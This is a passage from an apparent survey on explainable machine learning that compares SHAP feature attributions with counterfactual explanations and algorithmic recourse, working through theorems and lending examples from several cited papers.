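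To test sufficiency, Mothilal and colleagues held one top feature fixed and let the search for counterfactuals change all the others. This barely changed the search's success rate on Adult and German Credit, and lowered it by less than 20 percentage points on LendingClub with DiCE. They conclude that the top features are rarely sufficient. The test is stricter than their definition, though, because a single counterfactual counts against a feature even if the decision stays the same under nearly all other settings of the remaining features.

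They also derived an importance score from the counterfactuals themselves, by counting how often each feature changes. On German Credit, the correlation between DiCE's counts and LIME or SHAP was below 0.25, and it could become negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average were DiCE's top two in 98% of cases. Part of the disagreement arises because DiCE rewards counterfactuals for differing from one another, which spreads the changes over more features. The method of Wachter and colleagues has no such reward, and its counts correlated moderately with LIME and SHAP.

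### Equal scores for different decisions

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, found the same ambiguity in credit data. They first separate two problems, one of which has an easy remedy. Consider three yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, a reference where all are 0, and a system that says yes if this score is at least 1:

x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃

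The Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the score are 6, 6 and 10, so x₃ ranks first. But x₃ affects the score only if x₁ or x₂ is present, and either of those already guarantees a yes, so x₃ never changes the decision. Attributing the decision instead of the score corrects the ranking, giving values of ½, ½ and 0.

The other problem remains. The decision in this example is x₁ OR x₂, and replacing the score with x₁x₂ turns it into x₁ AND x₂ without changing the three values. A third score gives the same values again:

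x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + 3x₁x₂x₃

Here the decision is yes if all three features are present and no if exactly one is missing. Every feature is necessary, including x₃, even though its score is 0. The score is 0 because adding x₃ after both other features turns a no into a yes, adding it after only one of them turns a yes into a no, and these effects cancel. The same list of scores therefore fits three systems that need different changes to reverse the decision. The smallest change is removing x₁ and x₂ together in the first system, either x₁ or x₂ in the second, and any one of the three features in the third.

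Their credit study used 71,938 Lending Club loans and a simulated lender that refuses applicants whose estimated probability of default exceeds 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and income to change, with the average applicant as the reference. Changing either would have led to approval, and each had a SHAP value of ½ for the decision. They then lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, so that the lender would approve the loan only if both changed. The SHAP values were still ½ each. An applicant could not tell from these values whether asking for a smaller loan would be enough.

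With every feature free to change, SHAP scored the same features highest for two refused applications, Loan 1 and Loan 4. But Loan 1 had six irreducible sets of changes that led to approval, Loan 4 had 15, and they shared only one, the loan amount alone. These sets also depend on the reference values. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced the averages with values predicted from similar approved applicants, Loan 4 had only one set, income alone, instead of 15.

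A second study showed that sampling error can also change which features SHAP ranks highest. It simulated an advertiser that used Facebook Likes to target users over 50. One targeted user had liked 64 pages. In five runs of SHAP, only Paul McCartney's page was always among the top three, and the top three became stable only with eight times as many samples. A counterfactual search took a tenth of a second to find five pages the user had liked, and removing any one of these Likes would have ended the targeting. This was an easy case for counterfactuals, because the model's probability was 42%, just above the threshold of 41.1%.

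In a third study, a charity decided which households to write to by multiplying two models' predictions, the probability of a donation and its size. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the donation-size model but appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write. Fernández-Loría and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the averaging of positive and negative effects, as in the example with x₃. This case is less clear than that example because the negative value concerned only one of the two models behind the decision.

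### Positive scores for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more radical criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, using the logical explanations of the previous section. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. By the hitting-set duality, this is the same as belonging to at least one contrastive explanation. An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the decision or to change it. They argue that irrelevant features should score 0 and relevant features should not, and they show that exact Shapley values violate both requirements.

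Their example is the function (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃). It could describe a lender that approves employees (x₁) if they have a steady salary (x₂) and everyone else if they have savings (x₃). All eight combinations of feature values are equally likely in the background distribution.

| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Employee | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| employee, no steady salary, savings | reject | {1, 2} | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
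| employee, steady salary, savings | approve | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

The lender never considers an employee's savings, yet savings get a score of 1/8 for the first applicant. For the second applicant, being an employee gets a score of 0, although it belongs to a set of features that guarantees approval.

Splitting the average into single-reference games explains the first result. Savings get ½ against each of the two rejected people who are not employees, since savings would have helped those people, and 0 against the other six references. The average is 2 × ½ ÷ 8 = 1/8. This score is consistent with Shapley's dummy condition, because savings change the average payoff when the other features are unknown. If the background contains only the four kinds of approved applicant, as Counterfactual SHAP would require, savings get exactly 0. The criticism is therefore correct about the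 usual interpretation of SHAP, but in this case a reference that fits the question removes the problem.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses numerical outputs to construct a starker case, a small regression tree that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is present. When feature 1 is absent, the output is 3/2 with feature 2 and −1/2 without it. For an input with both features, feature 1 alone fixes the output, but its SHAP value is 0 and feature 2's is 1/4. Feature 1's contributions again cancel, because learning that it is present raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if this is learned first, and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if this is learned after feature 2.

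*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that such examples are tiny and artificial by arguing that they are already very numerous. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions of any larger number of variables. Neither argument establishes how often this happens in trained models, and the second paper lists the distribution of such functions as a topic for research.

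Estimation adds further errors. On six datasets with yes-or-no features, Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's feature rankings with those from exact Shapley values. The rankings agreed completely in only 3.5% of 3,200 cases.

### Shapley values of a different game

Huang and Marques-Silva at first thought it unlikely that a changed definition could repair the scores without making them much harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues later accepted the extra computation. They keep the Shapley value but attribute the problem to the payoff, the average output, and replace it with a test of sufficiency. The new payoff v(S) is 1 if holding the features in S at their values guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature's score is then 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

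For the rejected employee, the new scores are ½ for employment, ½ for the missing salary and 0 for savings. For the approved employee, they are 1/6 for employment, 2/3 for salary and 1/6 for savings. Salary ranks highest because both abductive explanations contain it. In the regression tree, feature 1 gets the full score of 1.

The new scores still can't distinguish AND from OR. Létoffé and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Define a second payoff w(S), which is 1 if changing the features in S can alter the decision. That is possible exactly when the features outside S don't guarantee the decision, so

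w(S) = 1 − v(features outside S)

Each order of arrival for v can be paired with its reverse for w. The features that come before i in one order come after it in the other, so by the equation, i makes the same contribution in both. Each order has exactly one reverse, so the averages are equal. The Shapley values are therefore the same whether the payoff is for guaranteeing the decision or for being able to change it.

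The argument also applies to the original example, because if v is the AND lender's payoff and the reference is a person with neither feature, then w is the OR lender's payoff. More generally, a feature that is necessary in one game is sufficient in the other and has the same score in both. Whatever the model, nobody can determine from a Shapley value alone whether a feature is necessary or sufficient.

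The repaired scores are also harder to compute. They are NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values take polynomial time under the same assumption of independent features. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a faster substitute, which runs the usual software on a function that returns 1 if the decision is unchanged and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the substitute never did. But for a model that already gives yes-or-no answers, this function is the model itself or its opposite, so savings in the lending example would still get a score with magnitude 1/8.

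Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still criticise ordinary SHAP. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, they treat the use of Shapley values in explanation as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

### When the top score identifies a necessary feature

Under certain conditions, a necessary feature must have the highest attribution score, though a high score doesn't prove that a feature is necessary. The conditions are that the attribution explains the model's decision rather than its score, that there is a single reference that received the other decision, and that the game is monotone. Monotone means that giving another feature its value from x never moves the decision away from the one x received. The payoff then starts at 0, ends at 1, and rises exactly once in each order in which the features can take their values from x. A feature's Shapley value is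 the share of orders in which it is the pivot, the feature whose change raises the payoff.

Suppose that resetting feature i alone to its reference value changes the decision. The proof that no other feature j can have a higher score takes four steps:

1. Without i the payoff is 0 even if all the other features are present. Because the game is monotone, it is 0 for every smaller set without i as well.
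2. If j is the pivot in some order, the payoff is 1 once j has arrived, so i must have arrived earlier.
3. Swap i and j in that order. Until i arrives, the payoff is now 0. When i arrives, the same features are present as when j was the pivot, so the payoff becomes 1 and i is the pivot.
4. Different orders remain different after the swap. Feature i is therefore the pivot in at least as many orders as j.

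If j is not necessary, its score is strictly lower than i's. When all the other features arrive first, i is the pivot whether it comes before or after j, and neither of these orders resulted from a swap in the third step. If both features are necessary, the argument applies in both directions, so their scores are equal. All necessary features therefore share the top score, and all other features score lower.

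A developer who wants to know whether resetting any single feature would change the decision therefore has to test only the top-ranked one. If resetting it doesn't change the decision, resetting any other feature won't either. The test is needed because a top-ranked feature isn't always necessary. Under OR, for example, both features share the top score, but neither is necessary.

The theorem can fail if any one of its conditions is dropped. In the example above, a necessary feature could have a Shapley value of 0 because the score with x₃ isn't monotone. The theorem can also fail when the score is explained instead of the decision. Suppose a model outputs yes if x₁ + 10 max(x₂, x₃) is at least 11, all three features are 1, and the reference is 0 for each. Only x₁ is necessary, but the Shapley values of the score are 1, 5 and 5. For the decision, they are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. With many references,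 a necessary feature can no longer have the largest Shapley value because it gets 0 against every reference that matches the input on that feature. This happened in the earlier example where 90% of the background dataset shared the decisive feature.

### Counting how often a feature changes

The change counts that Mothilal and colleagues used don't require Shapley values, but *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows when the two approaches give identical results after two adjustments. The first makes Counterfactual SHAP explain the decision instead of the score, so that the values add up to 1. The second divides each counterfactual's single point equally among the features it changes, so that each of c changed features receives 1/c. A feature's final importance is its average share over all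 counterfactuals.

The main example is the rule from the previous section, x₁ AND (x₂ OR (x₃ AND x₄)), where x₁ to x₄ are income, home, guarantor and savings. The example also includes two features that the rule ignores. The applicant has all six features, and the counterfactual lacks the first five.

| Feature | Shapley value | Adjusted change frequency |
|---|---|---|
| income | 7/12 | 1/5 |
| home | 3/12 | 1/5 |
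| guarantor | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| savings | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| fifth feature, changed but ignored | 0 | 1/5 |
| sixth feature, unchanged | 0 | 0 |

The home is the pivot if it comes after income but before at least one of the guarantor and savings. This happens in 6 of the 24 orders of the first four features. The guarantor is the pivot only if income and savings come before it and the home comes after it, which happens in 2 orders. Savings is likewise the pivot in 2 orders. Income is the pivot in the remaining 14, or 7/12 of the orders. It has the highest score, as the theorem requires, because losing it is enough for a rejection, but the frequencies can't show this.

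The two columns agree if the counterfactual contains no unnecessary change. Albini and colleagues call such a counterfactual maximally sparse, meaning that restoring any of the changed features, alone or in combination, brings back the original decision. In the Shapley game, the payoff is therefore 1 whenever at least one changed feature has its original value. The changed features are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores. Unchanged features never affect the payoff, so they get 0. The scores sum to 1, so each of the c changed features gets 1/c, which is its adjusted frequency. Averaging over several such counterfactuals preserves the equality.

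The paper lists {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} as the maximally sparse sets of changes in its example, but these are the abductive explanations and don't fit its definition of maximally sparse. For example, an applicant who loses both income and home is still rejected if only the home is restored. The sets that fit the definition are the contrastive explanations, {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

With the correct three sets as counterfactuals, both methods give ⅓ to income, ⅓ to the home, and 1/6 each to the guarantor and savings. Income and the home now tie, although only the loss of income leads to a rejection by itself. Removing the unnecessary changes makes the two methods agree. But unlike a list of the three sets, the average still doesn't show which changes lead to a rejection alone and which do so only in combination with another.

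To see how much each adjustment matters, Albini and colleagues compared the resulting feature rankings on 1,000 cases from each of three datasets (HELOC, Lending Club and Adult). As counterfactuals, they used the 100 nearest cases with the other decision. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Adjustment | Correlation between rankings before and after |
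|---|---|
| dividing each counterfactual's point among its changes | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| explaining the decision instead of the score, original counterfactuals | 0.89 |
| explaining the decision instead of the score, maximally sparse counterfactuals | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| removing unnecessary changes, Shapley values | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| removing unnecessary changes, change frequencies | 0.03 to 0.77 |

Removing unnecessary changes has by far the largest effect, especially on frequencies. This is expected, because changes that never affect the decision raise a feature's frequency but not its Shapley value. DiCE's counterfactuals sometimes contain unnecessary changes, which may also explain some of the low correlations that Mothilal and colleagues found.

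## Proofs that attributions cannot guarantee counterfactual answers

A Shapley value can mislead people about the effect of a change even if the model has only one feature and there is no credit to divide. In the quadratic example from Kumar and colleagues, x is standard normal and the score 2 − (x − 1)² averages 0. A person at x = 1 has a Shapley value of 2, but any change in x would lower their score. People at x = 0 and x = 2 both have a Shapley value of 1, although a small increase in x would raise the score of the person at 0 and lower that of the person at 2.

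Knowing your own x also doesn't tell you whether raising it would raise or lower the score. Suppose the score is instead 2 − (x + 1)², the mirror image of the first curve. The average is again 0, and a person at x = 0 again has a score of 1 and a Shapley value of 1, but now raising x lowers the score. Any method with the summation property must give this person the same attribution under both models, because the only feature receives the whole difference between the score and the average.

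### Opposite responses with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs of models exist for every input once the class of possible models is rich enough. They imagine someone who wants to know how a score responds when one feature moves by at most δ from its present value. This person has two hypotheses, for instance that the score rises with income and that it falls, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. The theorem has four conditions:

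- The attribution is complete, which is another name for the summation property.
- It is linear in a limited sense: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- At least some of the references lie more than δ away from x on the feature in question.
- The model class contains functions that follow either hypothesis within the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

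The unconditional version of SHAP meets the first two conditions, and so does integrated gradients if the model is suitably differentiable.

Bilodeau and colleagues measure a decision rule by its specificity, the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity, the probability of accepting the second when that is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. For every rule that uses only the attribution,

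specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better than random guessing.

For example, suppose an applicant's income is 0, the only reference income is 3, and the question concerns incomes between −1 and 1. In that interval, model A's score equals the income and model B's score equals minus the income. Above an income of 1, each score continues in a straight line whose slope we can choose freely. The attribution is f(0) − f(3), which is −1 for both models if both lines reach a score of 1 at an income of 3.

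| Income | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Score under B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A rule that receives only the number −1 must treat both models alike. If it chooses B with probability h, it is right about B with probability h and about A with probability 1 − h, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Knowing the applicant's score doesn't help, because it is 0 under both models. Assuming that scores change slowly doesn't help either, because neither line is steeper than 1. The same construction with other slopes produces any other attribution, including 0. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore object to a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result.

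The construction would fail if the reference had an income of 0.5. The attribution would then be −0.5 under A and 0.5 under B, because the reference would lie within the interval that the question is about. This is another reason to use close references. But the theorem applies again if even one reference lies outside the interval, so the 100 neighbours in Counterfactual SHAP offer no guarantee unless all of them are close on the feature in question.

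Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, summarise the theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a misreading, since SHAP has both properties. (Their own theorem concerns correlated features, whose ranking can reverse when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.)

### How often the inference fails

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether models like A and B are common. Bilodeau and colleagues first consider a family of models far too simple for the theorem to apply, with scores of the form axⁿ − x. Take n = 2, a person at x = 1, and references with mean 0 and variance m between ½ and 1. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, while the attribution is a(1 − m) − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between ½ and 1/(1 − m). If a follows a standard normal distribution, the probability of this is 29% to 31%, depending on m,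 and it approaches one half for higher powers of x. The distribution is arbitrary, but the example shows that the problem can occur even in simple models.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the network on the results. This showed whether raising or lowering the feature led to higher scores on average, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to it. Attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over random inputs near x, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing.

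The result for the first question is less damaging than it looks because it depends on the rule tested, which recommended raising a feature if its attribution exceeded some threshold. In a linear model the SHAP value is β(x − μ), so it has the opposite sign to the coefficient for a person below the mean. If half of all people are below the mean, the sign of the SHAP value gives the right direction only half of the time, even though dividing by x − μ would recover the coefficient exactly. This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean, since x is never below the minimum. The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it covers every rule, including those that use x and the references.

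### Gradients and direct queries

The theorem doesn't cover gradients because they don't have to sum to a particular value and don't depend on a reference. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that, for small enough changes, the gradient perfectly separates models that respond clearly to a feature from models that barely respond, while complete and linear methods do no better than guessing.

However, how small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model. For example, a score might be flat within 0.001 of an applicant's income and steep beyond that. Its gradient at that income would be 0, the same as for a constant score. The proof depends on a neighbourhood size specific to the given model, so it doesn't establish a single size that works for all differentiable models, although the proposition's wording suggests that it does.

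Running the model on changed inputs is more dependable. Suppose a score changes by at most 1 per unit of a feature, and we want to detect any response of 0.01 or more when the feature rises by up to 0.05. If the score has moved by 0.01 at some point, the feature must change by at least 0.01 in either direction before the score can return to its original value. The score therefore differs from that value over an interval of at least 0.02, or two-fifths of the range, and five random queries find a difference with probability at least 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. If the largest response is at the edge of the range, the share may be only one-fifth, and it takes 11 queries to exceed 90%. If the score doesn't respond at all, no query finds a difference, so the test gives no false positives.

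The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. With ten features, two-fifths becomes 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that over 90% sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 queries. That is feasible for a small model, but it is a lot of computation for one question about ten features.

### Recourse sensitivity

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both point towards recourse and be robust. Robustness here means continuity, so that people with similar inputs get similar explanations. The proof doesn't assume completeness or linearity, so a method can't avoid the result by giving up those properties.

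An attribution can be read as a direction, in which a positive number means raising a feature and a negative number means lowering it. Under this reading, the vector of changes x′ − x that leads from an input x to a counterfactual x′ is also an attribution.

A person at x can reach any input within a distance δ, perhaps with further restrictions, such as changing at most k features. Some of these inputs may satisfy the person, for example by raising the score by a required amount τ. An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if, for every x from which the person can reach at least one satisfactory input,

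φ(x) = αz, where α > 0 and x + z is a satisfactory input within reach

The definition of recourse sensitivity is lenient. The length of φ(x) doesn't matter, any successful direction will do, and people without recourse may receive any attribution. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports that 22.2% of denied individuals could not change their prediction, so any list of important features would have misled them. The nearest counterfactual always meets the definition, so recourse sensitivity is easy to achieve on its own.

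### Why the attribution has to jump

The conflict with continuity already occurs for the score f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the score by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. If any move to the right is enough, then so is the longest one, to x + 2, and the same holds for moves to the left. The gains from the longest moves are

right: (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4

left: (x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x

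The first gain is at least 1 if x ≥ −0.75, and the second if x ≤ 0.75. Only leftward moves work below −0.75, so the attribution must be negative there, and only rightward moves work above 0.75, so it must be positive there. In between, both directions work and the attribution may have either sign, but it can't be zero, because zero doesn't indicate a direction. Every x in this example therefore has recourse, and the attribution can't be zero at any of them. A continuous function that is negative at −1 and positive at 1 must be zero somewhere between them, so the attribution must be discontinuous.

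The table compares the gradient, 2x, with the SHAP value, which is x² − 1 if the references follow a standard normal distribution.

| x | Moves that gain at least 1 | Gradient | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | left | −4 | 3 |
| −0.5 | either | −1 | −0.75 |
| 0 | either | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | right | 1.8 | −0.19 |
| 2 | right | 4 | 3 |

Both methods are continuous here, so each must fail for some x. The gradient fails only at x = 0. The SHAP value, read as a direction, fails for everyone with x ≤ −1 or 0.75 < x ≤ 1, which is about 23% of people if they follow the same distribution as the references. Supplying the directions separately, as Counterfactual SHAP does with plus and minus signs, doesn't avoid the problem, because a sign can't change continuously from plus to minus.

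The conflict arises because some people can get recourse by moving in either direction. With a reach of 0.5 instead of 2, rightward moves gain enough only if x ≥ 0.75, and leftward moves only if x ≤ −0.75. Nobody in between has recourse, so the attribution may pass through zero there, and the gradient is both continuous and recourse sensitive. For people who can change only one feature, Fokkema and colleagues show that a robust attribution that provides recourse exists if and only if everyone with recourse can be assigned a single option that works for them, so that groups with different options never touch. With a reach of 2, everyone has recourse, so the leftward and rightward groups together cover the whole line and must meet somewhere.

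The general theorem holds for any reach, any threshold, and any measure of benefit that depends only on the old and new scores, as long as the person is neither satisfied from the start nor impossible to satisfy. In each such case, some continuous model has the same kind of overlap.

A squared score can also arise in a realistic task. Van Erven struggled to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card, which inspired an example in which a website accepts a portrait only if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background exceeds a threshold. In one rejected picture the two were equally bright, so darkening the background would have helped. But the gradient methods gave every pixel a value of 0, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value. Brightening or darkening the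 whole picture evenly does not change the contrast.

### Counterfactuals jump too

Since the nearest counterfactual always provides recourse, it cannot always be robust. Fokkema and colleagues show this with a two-feature model that rejects every input inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin. For a rejected input away from the centre, the nearest accepted input lies straight outwards, on the circle. A person at (0.01, 0) should therefore raise the first feature by 0.99, while a person at (−0.01, 0) should lower it by 0.99. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and whichever one is chosen, the advice conflicts with the advice for some neighbouring inputs.

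The problem in this example comes partly from requiring the smallest change. If people can move a distance of 2, advising everyone to raise the first feature gets them all out of the circle, and the advice never jumps because it is the same for everyone. But a person at (−0.9, 0) would have to move 1.9 instead of 0.1, and the advice would not help them if they could move less than 1.9.

### Rare inputs and simple models

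One objection is that the centre of a circle is only a single point. When the goal is one preferred class and there are no other constraints, the inputs with more than one nearest counterfactual always have measure zero, so a person drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being at one of them. Fokkema and colleagues reply that people near such a point are also affected, because somebody very similar to them gets very different advice. If people are evenly spread over the circle, 1% of them are within 0.1 of the centre, and for each of them there could be a person at most 0.2 away who gets the opposite advice. The share could be much larger in other models. Fokkema and colleagues note that in extreme cases everyone could be close to a jump in the advice, but they don't measure how common this is in trained models.

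Another reply is to use simpler models. For a linear score with a threshold, the nearest counterfactual always lies in the same direction, but adding one squared feature can bring back the conflict between robustness and recourse sensitivity. More generally, Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual is robust and recourse sensitive if the model's score is continuous and the inputs with the desired decision form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

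In the loan example, the inputs that lead to approval form a convex region, so the advice to an applicant who asks only for approval never jumps. If a rejected applicant would accept either approval or review, the inputs that lead to one or the other don't form a convex region, and the advice can jump even though all three scores are linear. The table shows the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, that gets each of two applicants with average debt and H = −1 out of rejection.

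| Income | Nearest other decision | Change in income | Change in debt | Change in history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.91 | approve | +0.59 | −0.59 | +0.79 |
| −0.93 | review | +0.27 | −0.27 | +1.10 |

The two applicants are almost identical, but they get different targets and noticeably different advice. Specifying the foil removes this jump in advice for this model, because each class has a convex region when all the scores are linear. It doesn't remove the jump for neural networks or tree ensembles, whose decision regions can have any shape.

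### Listing every option

Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority if it conflicts with robustness. They also suggest set-valued explanations, which give all the directions that work instead of just one. For the score x², the explanation is "left" below −0.75, "left or right" from −0.75 to 0.75, and "right" above 0.75. It still changes abruptly at the two endpoints, so it isn't continuous under the strictest definitions for sets. But people who are close together always have at least one option in common, which is arguably what robustness was supposed to achieve. Fokkema and colleagues don't support this suggestion with a theorem, and in a model with many features the full set of directions could be hard to compute or describe.

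They also suggest explaining the decision through a more abstract feature on which the score depends linearly. For the rejected portrait, the advice to increase the contrast would be correct for everyone and would let the user choose between a darker and a lighter background. Such a feature is difficult to find if the model is a large neural network.

### What an explanation can rule out

The two theorems concern attributions and recourse. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask the more basic question of whether an explanation reveals anything about a model's behaviour beyond a single prediction. They start with the class of functions that a user considers possible. The prediction for x rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it has some chance of narrowing down the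 outputs that the remaining functions could give on a random sample of other inputs. The table shows some of their results.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with bounded gradients that change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| any counterfactual | trees of any depth, differentiable functions | trees of limited depth |
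| nearest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth, differentiable functions |

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that SHAP values at x depend only on the average score and the function's outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. If the features are continuous, a random sample of other people almost certainly contains nobody with exactly the same income or debt. A sufficiently deep tree can therefore produce any outputs on that sample and still have the same SHAP values at x. This holds even for sums of single-feature trees, for which SHAP exactly recovers each feature's contribution at x. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so explaining more predictions doesn't help.

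The result for gradients fits the earlier example of a score that is flat near the applicant and steep farther away. If the gradient can change only at a limited rate, such a function is impossible, and the gradient at x restricts the scores nearby. But users have to know that the limit exists to rely on this, so Günther and colleagues recommend that explanations include information about how complex or stable the model is.

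Their definition treats every function as possible, however implausible, so a user who has good reason to expect a fairly regular model may learn something from an explanation that counts as uninformative under it. An explanation that counts as informative may also reveal very little. For trees of depth K, the proof uses a sample of about 2ᴷ inputs before the SHAP values restrict anything, which is over a million at depth 20.

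The nearest counterfactual is informative because every input closer to x gets the same decision as x. The original loan applicant's nearest counterfactual was at a straight-line distance of 0.35, so every application closer than that also goes to review. A counterfactual found by heuristic search has no such guarantee, and under this definition it gives no information about any other application. But it does give the correct decision for one input, which is all an applicant needs to know if they can submit exactly that application.

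## Whether the suggested changes are realistic and useful

Many people cannot make the changes that a counterfactual describes. For example, all three options that P²CE found for the person in the Adult data included being married. Making a suggested change may also alter other features.

### Features that people cannot change

Methods usually avoid unrealistic suggestions by restricting the search for counterfactuals. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish two kinds of restriction. Feasibility restrictions exclude changes a person can't make, such as becoming younger, while plausibility restrictions exclude profiles no one could have, such as a 22-year-old with 35 years of credit history.

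An explanation can mislead if it omits features that a person cannot change, even though it is sensible to omit them from the advice. Suppose a lender's score subtracts 5 points for an applicant's place of birth and 1 point for debt, and the applicant misses approval by 0.4 points. The advice to repay half of the debt is correct, but it hides that place of birth was by far the larger reason for the refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns that people may then believe they controlled an outcome that largely depended on something like race. A contrastive attribution should therefore include the fixed features that recourse leaves out.

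### Changes with side effects

Features also affect one another. Karimi and colleagues describe a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, whose lender approves a loan once this score reaches 0:

salary + 5 × balance − 225,000

The person's score is −25,000. Either the salary alone has to rise to $100,000 or the balance alone has to rise to $30,000.

But people save part of what they earn. Suppose that the balance follows the equation

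balance = 0.3 × salary + u

where u stands for everything else that affects this person's savings. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

1. Find u from the present facts: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, say $85,000, and keep u the same.
3. Recalculate the balance, which is now 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new score is 85,000 + 140,000 − 225,000 = 0, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Each additional dollar of salary adds 1 to the score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings.

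| Action | Salary | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75,000 | 25,000 | −25,000 |
| save 5,000 more | 75,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| earn 10,000 more, savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 | 0 |
| earn 25,000 more, savings stay the same | 100,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| earn 25,000 more, savings follow | 100,000 | 32,500 | 37,500 |

The fourth row is the ordinary counterfactual for salary. To reach it, the person would have to get the raise and then spend all the additional savings. Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest input, and evaluate the decision after the action has affected other features. They call such an action an intervention. They prove that acting on an ordinary counterfactual generally leads to exactly the input it describes only if the changed features don't influence any others.

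Side effects can also work against the applicant. In the earlier loan example, the approve score minus the review score is 2I − 2D, which is −1 for the applicant, and raising income by just over 0.5 leads to approval. But suppose the applicant can earn more only by taking a course on credit, and each unit of added income adds half a unit of debt. Income then has to rise by just over 1. If each unit of added income added a full unit of debt, no raise would lead to approval.

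Attributions have the same limitation. The gradient of the lender's score with respect to salary is 1, and SHAP with unconditional averages uses the same coefficient, but each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 to the score once savings increase as a result. Both methods describe how the model responds to its inputs, but not how the inputs affect each other.

Interventions are difficult to recommend because somebody has to know the equations that relate the features. Karimi and colleagues assume that these equations are complete and correct, and that no hidden factor influences several features at once. If this person saves only 10% of any raise, each extra dollar of income adds 1.5 to the score, and the recommended $10,000 raise leaves the score at −10,000. The ordinary advice to earn $100,000 would have worked, because higher savings can only help under this rule. *Counterfactual Explanations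 and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes recourse as a basis for trusting that one can avoid an unfavourable decision, and advice that fails after someone has followed it would destroy that trust.

### Counterfactuals far from any data

A model also makes decisions about inputs unlike any in its training data, and some of those decisions are artefacts of how it generalises. For instance, a random forest can have a small region of approvals surrounded by refusals, even though that region contains no approved training cases. A search for the nearest counterfactual may well end there.

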